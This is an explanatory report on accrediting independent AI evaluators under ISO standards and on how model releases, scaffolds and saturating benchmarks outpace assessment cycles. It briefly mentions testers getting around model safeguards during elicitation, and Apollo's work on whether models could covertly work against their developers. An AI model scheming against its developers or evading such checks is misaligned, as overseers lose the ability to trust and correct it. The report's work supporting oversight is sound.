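# Accreditation cycles for AI evaluators and the pace of frontier model releases

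## What accreditation says about an AI evaluator

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organization is competent to do particular testing, inspection or certification work. Laboratories that analyze drinking water or test crash helmets commonly hold it, and it gives customers and regulators a reason to rely on test reports they cannot check themselves. In the past few years, independent organizations known as evaluators have begun testing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities (such as skill at hacking or biology), behavior nobody asked for, and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They usually put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyze the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Policy researchers and some legislators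 now want evaluators to be licensed or accredited.

### The chain of trust

Most people who read an AI evaluator's report cannot repeat its tests, so they need another reason to believe the evaluator is competent. An accreditation body can provide one by sending assessors to examine the evaluator's staff, methods and records. These bodies are usually national organizations that get their authority from government, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Bodies in different countries also evaluate one another, and mutual recognition of test results between countries depends on these peer evaluations.

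No one above the evaluator in this chain tests the model. The foreign peers look at how the accreditation body assesses laboratories, and the accreditation body looks at how the evaluator works. If a test no longer reveals what the newest models can do, either the evaluator or an assessor who understands the subject well has to notice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the staff of the frontier companies. An accreditation body would presumably have to recruit its technical experts from the same pool.

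### Accreditation, certification, designation and audit

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17011, 2017), the international standard for accreditation bodies, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that formally demonstrates a body's "competence to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks". Conformity assessment covers testing, inspection, certification and similar work. Each accreditation has a scope, which lists the activities for which the body has shown its competence, and the holder may not claim accreditation for anything outside it.

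NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) accredits iBeta Quality Assurance, a Colorado laboratory, for biometrics testing from 8 September 2025 to 30 September 2026. Issued through an accreditation program that NIST runs, it attests technical competence "for a defined scope" and a working quality management system. Scopes can be narrower still: according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*, the French accreditation body COFRAC accredited CLR Labs for a list of individual test standards, such as those for spoofed fingerprints, spoofed faces and injected video.

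Certification, unlike accreditation, confirms that a product, a person or a management system meets a set of requirements. A certifier may itself be accredited. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that the British and Dutch accreditation bodies accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies companies' AI management systems under that accreditation. The accreditation bodies confirmed that BSI is a competent certifier but did not judge any company's AI. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to stop its clients from implying that the body has approved a product, so an accredited evaluator could not present a model it had tested as one that the accreditation body endorses.

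Designation is a public authority's decision that a body may perform a function under a particular law. The authority may consider accreditation, but accreditation does not confer designation. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reported in October 2026 that BSI was still working toward designation as a "notified body", an assessor with legal standing under the EU's AI Act, and that until it succeeds its biometric AI service can only help clients prepare for the official assessment. California's September 2026 law on independent verification organizations also provides for a state agency to designate them.

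Finally, an audit examines a particular organization's records, activities or claims and reaches a conclusion about them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word for a third party's verification of a developer's safety and security claims. Such an audit assesses the developer, while accreditation assesses the party doing the checking. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Accreditation is meant to hold over many engagements because it concerns the checker's ongoing ability to do the work.

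Everyday usage doesn't follow these distinctions closely. The headline of a Straits Times report, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), uses "certify" for what the text describes as accreditation of testing firms. CREST, a cybersecurity industry body, accredits penetration testers for their use of AI against its own requirements (Professional Security, *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited*, 2026). Neither scheme is obviously worse for this, but a reader who sees the word "accredited" has to ask who granted the accreditation, for which tasks and against which standard.

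### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, is the standard for testing laboratories. It is meant to let laboratories show that they "operate competently and generate valid results", in ISO's words as quoted in a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs. Five of its requirements are most relevant to an AI evaluator.

The laboratory must be impartial, which in practice means identifying the relationships and pressures that could bias its results and showing how it removes or limits them. The standard does not forbid payment by the firm whose product is being tested, and most accredited laboratories depend on such payments for income. The laboratory must also define the competence each job requires and keep evidence that its staff have it.

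The requirement on methods is the most demanding of the five for this field. A laboratory that uses a published standard method has to verify that it can perform the method properly, but one that invents or modifies a method also has to validate it, by producing evidence that the method measures what it is meant to measure for the intended use. Frontier evaluators mostly use their own methods, so nearly all their work would require validation. This evidence is hard to get. An evaluator cannot let someone try to release a pathogen to find out whether a model would help, so it tests a safer stand-in and must then argue that success on the stand-in is evidence about the real task. Kalkar and colleagues make a related point, that skill in applying a method does not establish that the method can support the claims made from it.

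ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. An AI model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and an evaluator can easily measure this variation by repeating the test. But repeated runs can't show how much higher the score might have been with better prompts or tools. The laboratory must also keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original ones. For an AI evaluator, these records would need to cover the exact model, the surrounding software, the prompts and the transcripts.

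None of this was written with language models in mind, but the standard has already been extended to software. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 23532-1:2021* describes a technical specification that builds on ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories evaluating the security of IT products.

### The parts of a frontier evaluation

An evaluator that wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network has to settle seven things, and its answer depends on all of them.

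An evaluation finding needs to specify the model version, because developers produce many versions of a model, train them further and change them after release. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding on one version needs review when the developer deploys an updated version or the surrounding technology changes.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, described the access it wanted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). It asked for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often work with limited model access, limited information and little time.

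A bare language model only produces text, so for a hacking test the evaluator adds a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, instructions, error handling and a loop in which it can act, see the result and act again. The evaluator then tries to get the model to show its full ability, which is called *elicitation*. The Institute listed rewording prompts, adjusting settings, further training and getting around safeguards as methods, and admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker might. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes its prompts on the tasks it later uses for the test, so the Institute kept the tuning tasks separate from the test tasks.

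The *task set* is what the model has to do. For hacking, one common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a hidden string in a target computer system. Other task sets consist of written questions, open-ended probing by human experts, or studies that compare people working with the model against people working without it. The time required varies widely. In the Institute's 2024 scheme, the light, automated tier took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while the heaviest tier could take several weeks.

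*Grading* turns the model's output into a result. For long written answers, which are harder to score than a captured flag, the Institute used a second language model as the grader. It followed a rubric written by human experts and was calibrated against their scores. The measuring instrument in this case is itself an AI model, which may change or go out of use.

Finally, the *report* states the result and what follows from it. The Institute drafted much of this before it received a model, fixing the tasks, the scoring and the general form of the claims. It left the final prompts, tool set-up and settings open because it could only work those out with the model in hand. So even a careful evaluator cannot fix its whole method before the test.

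The developer controls the first two of the seven. An evaluator may be able to test a model with its safeguards off, but its accreditation would look the same whether or not it ever got the chance.

### Who evaluates frontier models now

Governments do some of this work. The UK institute has tested models before release since its early days, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also does so. Both countries belong to an international network of institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership is weak evidence of capacity to test models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the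 network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running models.

Few AI evaluators exist outside government, and since September 2026 some have begun working inside the developers. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator, and each side expects to invest at least US$1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic also gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a Californian non-profit. One security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that "six people cannot audit a frontier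 AI lab". On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its own embedded assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch it, while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so the four may not all be evaluators in the same sense.

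It is not clear how an ISO/IEC 17025 assessor would judge the impartiality of these arrangements. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it model access and usage credits. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

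As of 4 December 2026, no accreditation body appears to have publicly announced accrediting a frontier evaluator to ISO/IEC 17025 for dangerous-capability testing, though a national register could list one that nobody publicized. This is consistent with Kalkar and colleagues, who wrote in November that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist. Their claim seems right for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, but it is slightly too broad if it is meant to cover all AI testing, because Singapore has a programme for firms that test AI applications.

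Among many proposals, Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors with tiers and specialties, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. In 2024 the UK institute considered the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Someone who fully accepts this objection to certifying models could still want to know which evaluators are competent. But the immaturity of the science is a problem for accreditation too, because assessors need some agreed idea of what competent work looks like, and in this field that idea keeps changing.

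An accreditation body fully reassesses an evaluator every few years, with smaller checks in between. Developers release new models within months, and scaffolds, elicitation and task sets change along with them, so it is unclear what accreditation shows about an evaluator's current work.

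## The accreditation cycle and the checks inside it

How often an accreditation body must check a laboratory depends mainly on one clause of ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. ISO reviewed the current edition (ISO, 2017) in 2023 and kept it in force. Each accreditation body writes its own rules within the limits of that clause, and those rules are often stricter.

### What ISO/IEC 17011 requires

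A cycle begins when the accreditation body decides to grant accreditation, or to renew it after a full reassessment, and may last no more than five years. During that time the body must follow a planned programme of assessments for each laboratory. ISO requires the body to assess a sample of the laboratory's scope at least every two years and to leave no more than two years between on-site assessments.

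An accreditation body that finds an on-site assessment inapplicable can use another technique, such as a remote assessment, if it achieves the same objective and the body justifies the choice. AI evaluators may need this exception often, since much of their work can happen on remote servers and there may be little for a visitor to see. The standard's definition of remote assessment already includes "virtual sites", meaning online environments where people carry out processes.

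Over the cycle, assessors must see activities that are representative of the laboratory's scope. Before the cycle ends, the accreditation body must also carry out a reassessment to confirm the laboratory's competence and cover every requirement of the standard it works to. Those requirements concern matters such as staff, methods and records, so covering them all does not mean checking every test on the scope. On a permissive reading, a laboratory could hold accreditation for a test through an entire cycle without an assessor looking at it, provided the assessors had looked at similar tests.

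The accreditation body must also consider risk when it plans the cycle and when it selects activities for each assessment. ISO introduced risk in the 2017 edition. The clause gives no scale or formula for it, so accreditation bodies must decide for themselves what makes a laboratory risky. In Germany, DAkkS's *Surveillance phase* ties planning to the complexity of a laboratory's activities "and in particular their stability". In Britain, TheBigRedGuide reported on a UKAS project for construction testers, presented to customers in July 2021, that gives weight to past performance and makes more use of remote assessment. These two considerations could conflict for an AI evaluator, since a good record would justify lighter checks even though the instability of its field would call for heavier ones.

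### How accreditation bodies apply the clause

UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) describes a four-year accreditation cycle in unusual detail. Some of those details may have changed, because the current edition is the fourth, from March 2025 (UKAS, 2026), and UKAS consulted on a draft fifth edition until January 2026 (UKAS, 2025). The Irish accreditation body, INAB, uses a five-year cycle. Both bodies' rules cover testing laboratories and other accredited organizations.

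Certifiers, which check companies' management systems, often come under separate rules. The *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) from ANAB, an American accreditation body, applies only to them.

| Source of the rule | Who comes under it | Maximum or usual cycle | Checks inside the cycle | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Every kind of accredited body | At most 5 years | Sample of scope at least every 2 years; at most 2 years between on-site assessments | All requirements of the standard |
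| UKAS (UK) | Laboratories and others | 4 years | First at about 6 months, then yearly | 6 months before expiry; all management-system requirements, sample of technical work |
| INAB (Ireland) | Laboratories and others | 5 years | Normally every 12 months | Every 5 years |
| DAkkS (Germany) | Laboratories and others | Within ISO's 5-year limit | Interval set by risk for each activity | All requirements and the entire scope |
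| ANAB (US) | Certifiers of management systems only | At most 5 years | Office assessment and witnessed audit, each at least yearly | Office assessment in the last year |

ANAB's figures apply to certifiers, not laboratories. A certifier's main work is auditing clients, so ANAB's assessors watch some of those audits as well as visiting the certifier's office. *Accreditation Criteria for Management System Certification Bodies* (2021), from IAS, another American accreditation body, sets a four-year cycle. Assessors must witness audits covering the certifier's full scope during the first cycle, but afterwards IAS may spread this over two cycles (eight years). An organization that tests AI models would come under the laboratory rules, while one that certifies developers' safety management would come under the certifier rules.

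A certificate that lasts about a year does not by itself show that an assessor visits every year. The NIST certificate for iBeta, the biometrics laboratory, for example, runs for a little under thirteen months.

### Four clocks

People discussing whether accreditation keeps up with AI tend to conflate four periods: the accreditation cycle, the surveillance interval, the time it takes to extend a laboratory's scope of accreditation, and the time a laboratory is allowed for moving to a revised standard.

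The cycle determines when the laboratory must pass a full reassessment and obtain a new decision. At UKAS, someone who took no part in the assessment must approve the renewal.

The surveillance interval is the time between the smaller checks. After one of these visits, UKAS lets the lead assessor confirm that accreditation continues, without the same independent review, unless the scope has to change. If the assessors find that the laboratory has broken a requirement, the laboratory has up to a month to submit evidence that it has corrected the problem.

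A laboratory can apply to extend its scope to a new test at any time, but UKAS wants the application at least three months before the assessment. After the assessment, the laboratory has up to three months to show that it has corrected any failings. A laboratory that applied three months ahead and took the full three months to make corrections would therefore wait about six months, plus the time UKAS took to make its final decision. A simple extension that UKAS could assess from documents might be faster.

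Accreditation could also take much longer. If UKAS has never accredited a particular kind of work, it may first need to set up a development project, which it warns is likely to add cost and time. The first evaluators to seek accreditation for dangerous-capability tests would probably be in this position. Even in established fields, new applicants to A2LA, an American accreditation body, need about five months on average.

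While it waits, the laboratory can run the new test but can't claim accreditation for it. Flexible scopes let a laboratory change its methods within agreed limits. In its policy on them, UKAS acknowledges that precisely worded scopes came to seem restrictive because they couldn't easily include new or modified activities, even when the laboratory had already shown competence in related ones.

The transition period starts when a standards committee publishes a new edition. UKAS then issues a bulletin with an internationally agreed timeframe, and may ask laboratories to analyse the gaps between their current practice and the new text. APEM's *UKAS accreditation certificate* describes the British company's move to the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025. UKAS assessed APEM against the new edition and checked that it was still technically competent during the company's tenth annual audit, which took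 one day. The assessors looked at APEM's structure, documented procedures and handling of contracts, and watched its laboratory methods in use.

Transition periods can be long. IAS gives certifiers until 2026 to move to the 2024 editions of the standards it lists, and until 2027 for the 2025 editions. UKAS has published bulletins on moves to 2026 editions of three standards, including ISO 9001 on quality management. Transitions don't help much with a new AI model, because they only bring laboratories into line with new wording in a standard. The wording of ISO/IEC 17025 has not changed since 2017, so no transition to a new edition has required laboratories to change while frontier evaluation was developing.

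### Changes to report and assessments out of turn

An accredited laboratory must inform the accreditation body "without delay" of significant changes relevant to its accreditation. ISO's examples are changes to the laboratory's legal, commercial or ownership status, top management and key personnel, resources and locations, scope, and other matters that could affect its ability to meet the requirements. UKAS adds significant complaints and work that did not meet requirements. The magazine The Biomedical Scientist advises medical laboratories to tell UKAS about changes "however trivial they may seem", so that it can decide whether to shift the focus of the next visit or require an extension of scope.

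An AI evaluator would have to report the departure of the person who ran its hacking tests. A large new contract with a developer whose models it tests would probably count as a change in its commercial position. A developer's release of a more capable model is harder to classify, because it may make the evaluator's tests too easy without changing anything about the evaluator itself. The catch-all about "other matters" could cover this, but only once someone at the evaluator had noticed the problem and judged it significant.

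The accreditation body can also come back early. ISO/IEC 17011 allows but does not require it to conduct extraordinary assessments after complaints, changes or other matters that could affect the laboratory's ability to meet the requirements. UKAS's reasons for an extra assessment include a complaint, a change of legal entity, a return from suspension, and a need for more assurance about a weak area.

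UKAS also makes unannounced visits, for instance when a third party or a whistle-blower raises a serious concern that does not justify suspension. It may warn the laboratory the day before, so that staff can let the assessors in and have work for them to watch, but it does not send a plan before the visit. DAkkS can order extraordinary surveillance at any time in justified cases, and it can shorten the regular interval on the assessment team's recommendation.

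These powers are broad enough that an accreditation body could reassess an evaluator after a major model release without any change to ISO/IEC 17011. But most of the triggers depend on somebody sending information. Complaints work well when a customer can see that a result is wrong, as when a second laboratory gets a different reading from the same water sample, but the customer of a frontier evaluation usually has no second result to compare.

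### One laboratory's first four years

Suppose UKAS accredits an evaluator for two kinds of test, hacking challenges and written questions about biology. UKAS's 2021 rules would set the following schedule.

| Month | Event | What the assessors look at |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Initial assessment | Both kinds of test, normally with staff carrying them out, and the whole supporting management system |
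| 0 | UKAS grants accreditation and publishes the scope | No visit |
| 6 | First surveillance | A sample of the tests and of the management system |
| 18 | Second surveillance | Another sample, chosen partly in light of what has changed |
| 30 | Third surveillance | Another sample |
| 42 | Reassessment | All management-system requirements, and enough of the tests to complete coverage of the scope |
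| 48 | Accreditation expires unless UKAS has renewed it | No visit |

UKAS may send the laboratory a survey before a surveillance visit or reassessment and use the answers to judge risk and decide how much assessor time to allow. During a visit, the assessors interview staff, watch them work and review records. They may ask for documents such as training records, internal audits, impartiality arrangements, evidence that methods are valid, and results from proficiency tests, in which several laboratories test the same item. For the hacking challenges, an assessor might watch a run, trace a published score back to its transcripts, and read the evaluator's reasons for thinking that success on the challenges is relevant to real attacks.

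How much assessors see depends on what they sample. The *Assessment Cycle Matrix* (2024) is a form that SADCAS, a southern African accreditation body, uses for organizers of proficiency tests. At each visit, the team leader marks on it whether each clause of the relevant standard was fully assessed, partly assessed or not assessed. UKAS assessors must say in their closing meeting that they may have missed failings, because an assessment checks only a sample.

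The reassessment in month 42 need not cover the full scope, although Ringrow and Bryant's *Maintain and Extend Accreditation* described UKAS reassessments as doing so. The 2021 rules let the assessors sample the technical work, as long as they cover the whole scope at some point in the four years. If they had looked at the hacking challenges in month 18 and found nothing wrong, they could concentrate on the biology questions in month 42. DAkkS is stricter and reassesses the entire scope.

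### Why the gap between checks matters more than the cycle

A laboratory can lose its competence at any time, for example when its only specialist in a method leaves. How long this can go unnoticed depends mostly on how often assessors visit, and little on the length of the accreditation cycle. INAB's cycle is a year longer than UKAS's, but both normally visit every 12 months, so an unreported lapse under either could last up to about 12 months before a visit, or six on average if lapses are equally likely at any time.

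ISO/IEC 17011 would also let an accreditation body combine a four-year cycle with visits every two years. A lapse at one of its laboratories could then last 24 months before a visit, or 12 on average. Supervision would be looser than in Ireland, even though the cycle would be shorter.

European accreditation bodies have faced this problem in their work with certifiers. European Accreditation, their regional association, received a question about a rule fixing the number of witnessed audits per cycle. According to the question, the rule undermines harmonization because some countries have four-year cycles and others five-year ones. Certifiers on a five-year cycle would have a fifth fewer witnessed audits per year. An international committee later agreed to count witnessed audits over a standard first period of five years, whatever the national cycle.

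A particular test can go unchecked for longer than the gap between visits, because most visits cover only part of the scope. If the assessors work through the scope in rotation, the time between checks of any one test is the gap between visits divided by the share of the scope each visit covers. With yearly visits that each cover a quarter of the tests, assessors check a given test every four years. With full-scope visits every two years, they would check it twice as often.

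UKAS requires only that assessors cover every technical activity at least once in each four-year cycle, which is looser than a regular rotation. Assessors could check the hacking challenges in month 6 and not again until the next cycle's reassessment in month 90, seven years later, and still meet this minimum. UKAS can cover riskier activities more often, so it would probably not leave such a long gap for a test it considered risky, but its general rules don't prevent it.

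The usual defence of sampling is that a laboratory's tests share a management system, so assessors who find sound training and careful validation behind the tests they examine have some reason to trust the rest. This inference is reasonable where methods are stable and the main danger is carelessness. It is weaker for an AI evaluator, because its hacking challenges could become too easy for new models while its biology questions stayed difficult and its records stayed in good order.

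More frequent and fuller visits would narrow these gaps, but laboratories pay for assessors' time. UKAS's terms, published on the government procurement site Contracts Finder, give each accredited customer a four-year programme with an estimate of the effort involved. Visiting every six months instead of every year would roughly double the number of visits in that programme, and the accreditation body would need to find more assessors for AI evaluators from an already small pool.

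## What changes in a frontier evaluation, and how fast

Between surveillance visits, new models, new scaffolds and worn-out task sets each make a different part of an evaluator's competence out of date. A more capable model requires harder tasks, a new scaffold requires engineering and another round of elicitation, and a worn-out task set requires building and validating a replacement.

### Models

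Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also records which model held the highest score on each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leaders through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

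Dividing the length of each period in an accreditation cycle by seven weeks gives the number of new leaders an evaluator could expect in that period, assuming the pace stays the same.

| Period | Length | New leaders (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| From accreditation to UKAS's first surveillance visit | 6 months | About 4 |
| Between yearly surveillance visits | 1 year | About 7 |
| Longest gap ISO allows between on-site assessments | 2 years | About 15 |
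| UKAS's accreditation cycle | 4 years | About 30 |
| Longest cycle ISO allows | 5 years | About 37 |

If an evaluator waited six months for UKAS to extend its scope to a new test, about four new models would take the lead before the evaluator could claim accreditation for that test.

These counts overstate how often an evaluator needs new skills. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro, for example, passed GPT-5 by less than half a point in October 2025. An evaluator that could test one could presumably test the other with the same tasks and much the same scaffold.

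Counting leaders also misses most releases. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had led for the twelve weeks since its release on 9 June, and developers had released at least 20 other models in that time. Some of these matter to evaluators even though they trail the leader. Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code, both released in June, so their developers cannot withdraw the models if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

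Releases continued through the autumn. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic soon followed with Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI Security Institute and METR tested before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival index from Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its own index. Epoch changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so these models don't belong in the earlier count of 17.

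### How fast the tasks need to get longer

The *task horizon* is a better guide than a count of leaders to how much harder an evaluator's tasks need to become. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

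METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its previous task set. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes to METR a slower estimate for software tasks, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar estimates for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, after estimating eight months in November 2025. Two models that AISI tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, went well beyond both trends, but AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

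The table shows how much longer tasks would become if each past rate held. These figures are not forecasts.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 1 year (arithmetic) | Growth over 2 years (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |
| METR, since 2024, previous task set | 109 days | 10 times | 104 times |
| Software tasks, as reported by Help Net Security | 4.2 months | 7 times | 52 times |
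| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 6 times | 34 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 3 times | 8 times |

The two-year column matches the longest gap ISO allows between on-site assessments. Its range, from 8 times to nearly 300 times, is too wide for planning a task set two years ahead, but even the slowest rate is fast compared with an accreditation cycle.

Suppose UKAS accredits an evaluator whose longest hacking tasks take a skilled person eight hours, and the best model at the time has a horizon of one hour. After three doublings, the best model would complete half of the longest tasks, and the evaluator would have few tasks left that could measure a stronger one. This takes about nine months at METR's doubling time of 89 days, and about fourteen at AISI's 4.7 months. On UKAS's schedule, both dates fall between the visits in months 6 and 18. At the older doubling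 time of eight months, it would take two years, which falls between the visits in months 18 and 30.

Time horizons probably overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes METR's tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In November, Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

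This matters less for evaluators than it might seem, because most of them also build clean tasks that a program can score. A model may finish every task in an evaluator's set while still being a long way from breaking into a real company, and the evaluator then can't tell how far away it is. Longer tasks are slower and more expensive to make, since someone must design them and find skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

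### Scaffolds

The clearest evidence that a scaffold can change a result comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all of them. The benchmark also measures how many actions a model takes compared with a typical person.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize used two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and they differed in what the model could carry from one move to the next. A game takes many separate requests to the model, which keeps nothing between them unless the scaffold supplies it again.

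The Standard harness returns the notes the model writes for itself on later turns, but not the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long, a process called compaction.

The headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but these explain little of the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

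ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard harness. The harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which makes the scores comparable, and ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions. Results with the adapter show how well a model performs with the tools its developer made for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results, labeled separately.

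An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would usually care more about how a model performs with the best available scaffold, because a criminal who wants to use the model for hacking will choose whatever works best. An evaluator that tested only with a plain, uniform scaffold could therefore report that a model lacks an ability it has. But to find out whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, an evaluator would need to hold the scaffold constant.

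The harness is therefore part of the method, and an evaluator that replaced the Standard harness with the adapter would have to validate the modified method under ISO/IEC 17025. A scope of accreditation that listed only "ARC-AGI-3" would cover two measurements that differ by 37 points. Reporters missed the same distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, a difference The Next Web had itself left out when it published the comparison.

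Scaffolds have no equivalent of Epoch's list of leaders, so their pace is harder to state, but ARC-AGI-3 gives one dated example. ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, showed that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction had tripled the company's scores. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. About five weeks after that publication, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses.

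Within five months of launch, OpenAI had shown that ARC Prize's harness left out much of what OpenAI's models could do. ARC Prize had not been careless, and the harness still does the job it was designed for. But OpenAI knew which features its own model was trained to use, an advantage most evaluators lack. An independent evaluator would have to learn this from the developer or by testing the model.

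### Task sets

Task sets fail in several ways, and the working lives of three well-known benchmarks give an idea of how quickly.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's collection of mathematics problems, became *saturated* about 14 months after its launch, meaning that the best models solved nearly everything in it. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5, released that June, reached 88%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

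For much of those 14 months the test could not separate good models from mediocre ones, because nearly all scored close to zero. It was useful for perhaps eight or nine months, and it contained mistakes for part of that time. Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Models saturated the corrected tier within three months.

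SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months. It consists of 500 real software problems, and a model has to write a fix for each that passes automatic tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after human reviewers had checked the problems, and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI had found *contamination*, meaning that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had broken tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but retracted that recommendation less than ten months later.

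Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, and broken tests make it look less capable. When a benchmark is saturated, the evaluator can state only a minimum level of capability. Broken tests and saturation are the most serious problems for an evaluator trying to establish that a model is *not* dangerous. Saturation shows up in the scores, but OpenAI found the broken tests only by rechecking individual problems a year and a half after reviewers had approved them.

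Whether a task set is saturated can also depend on the harness. About six months after launch, ARC-AGI-3 was saturated with the Provider Adapter but still had more than a third of its score range left with the Standard harness.

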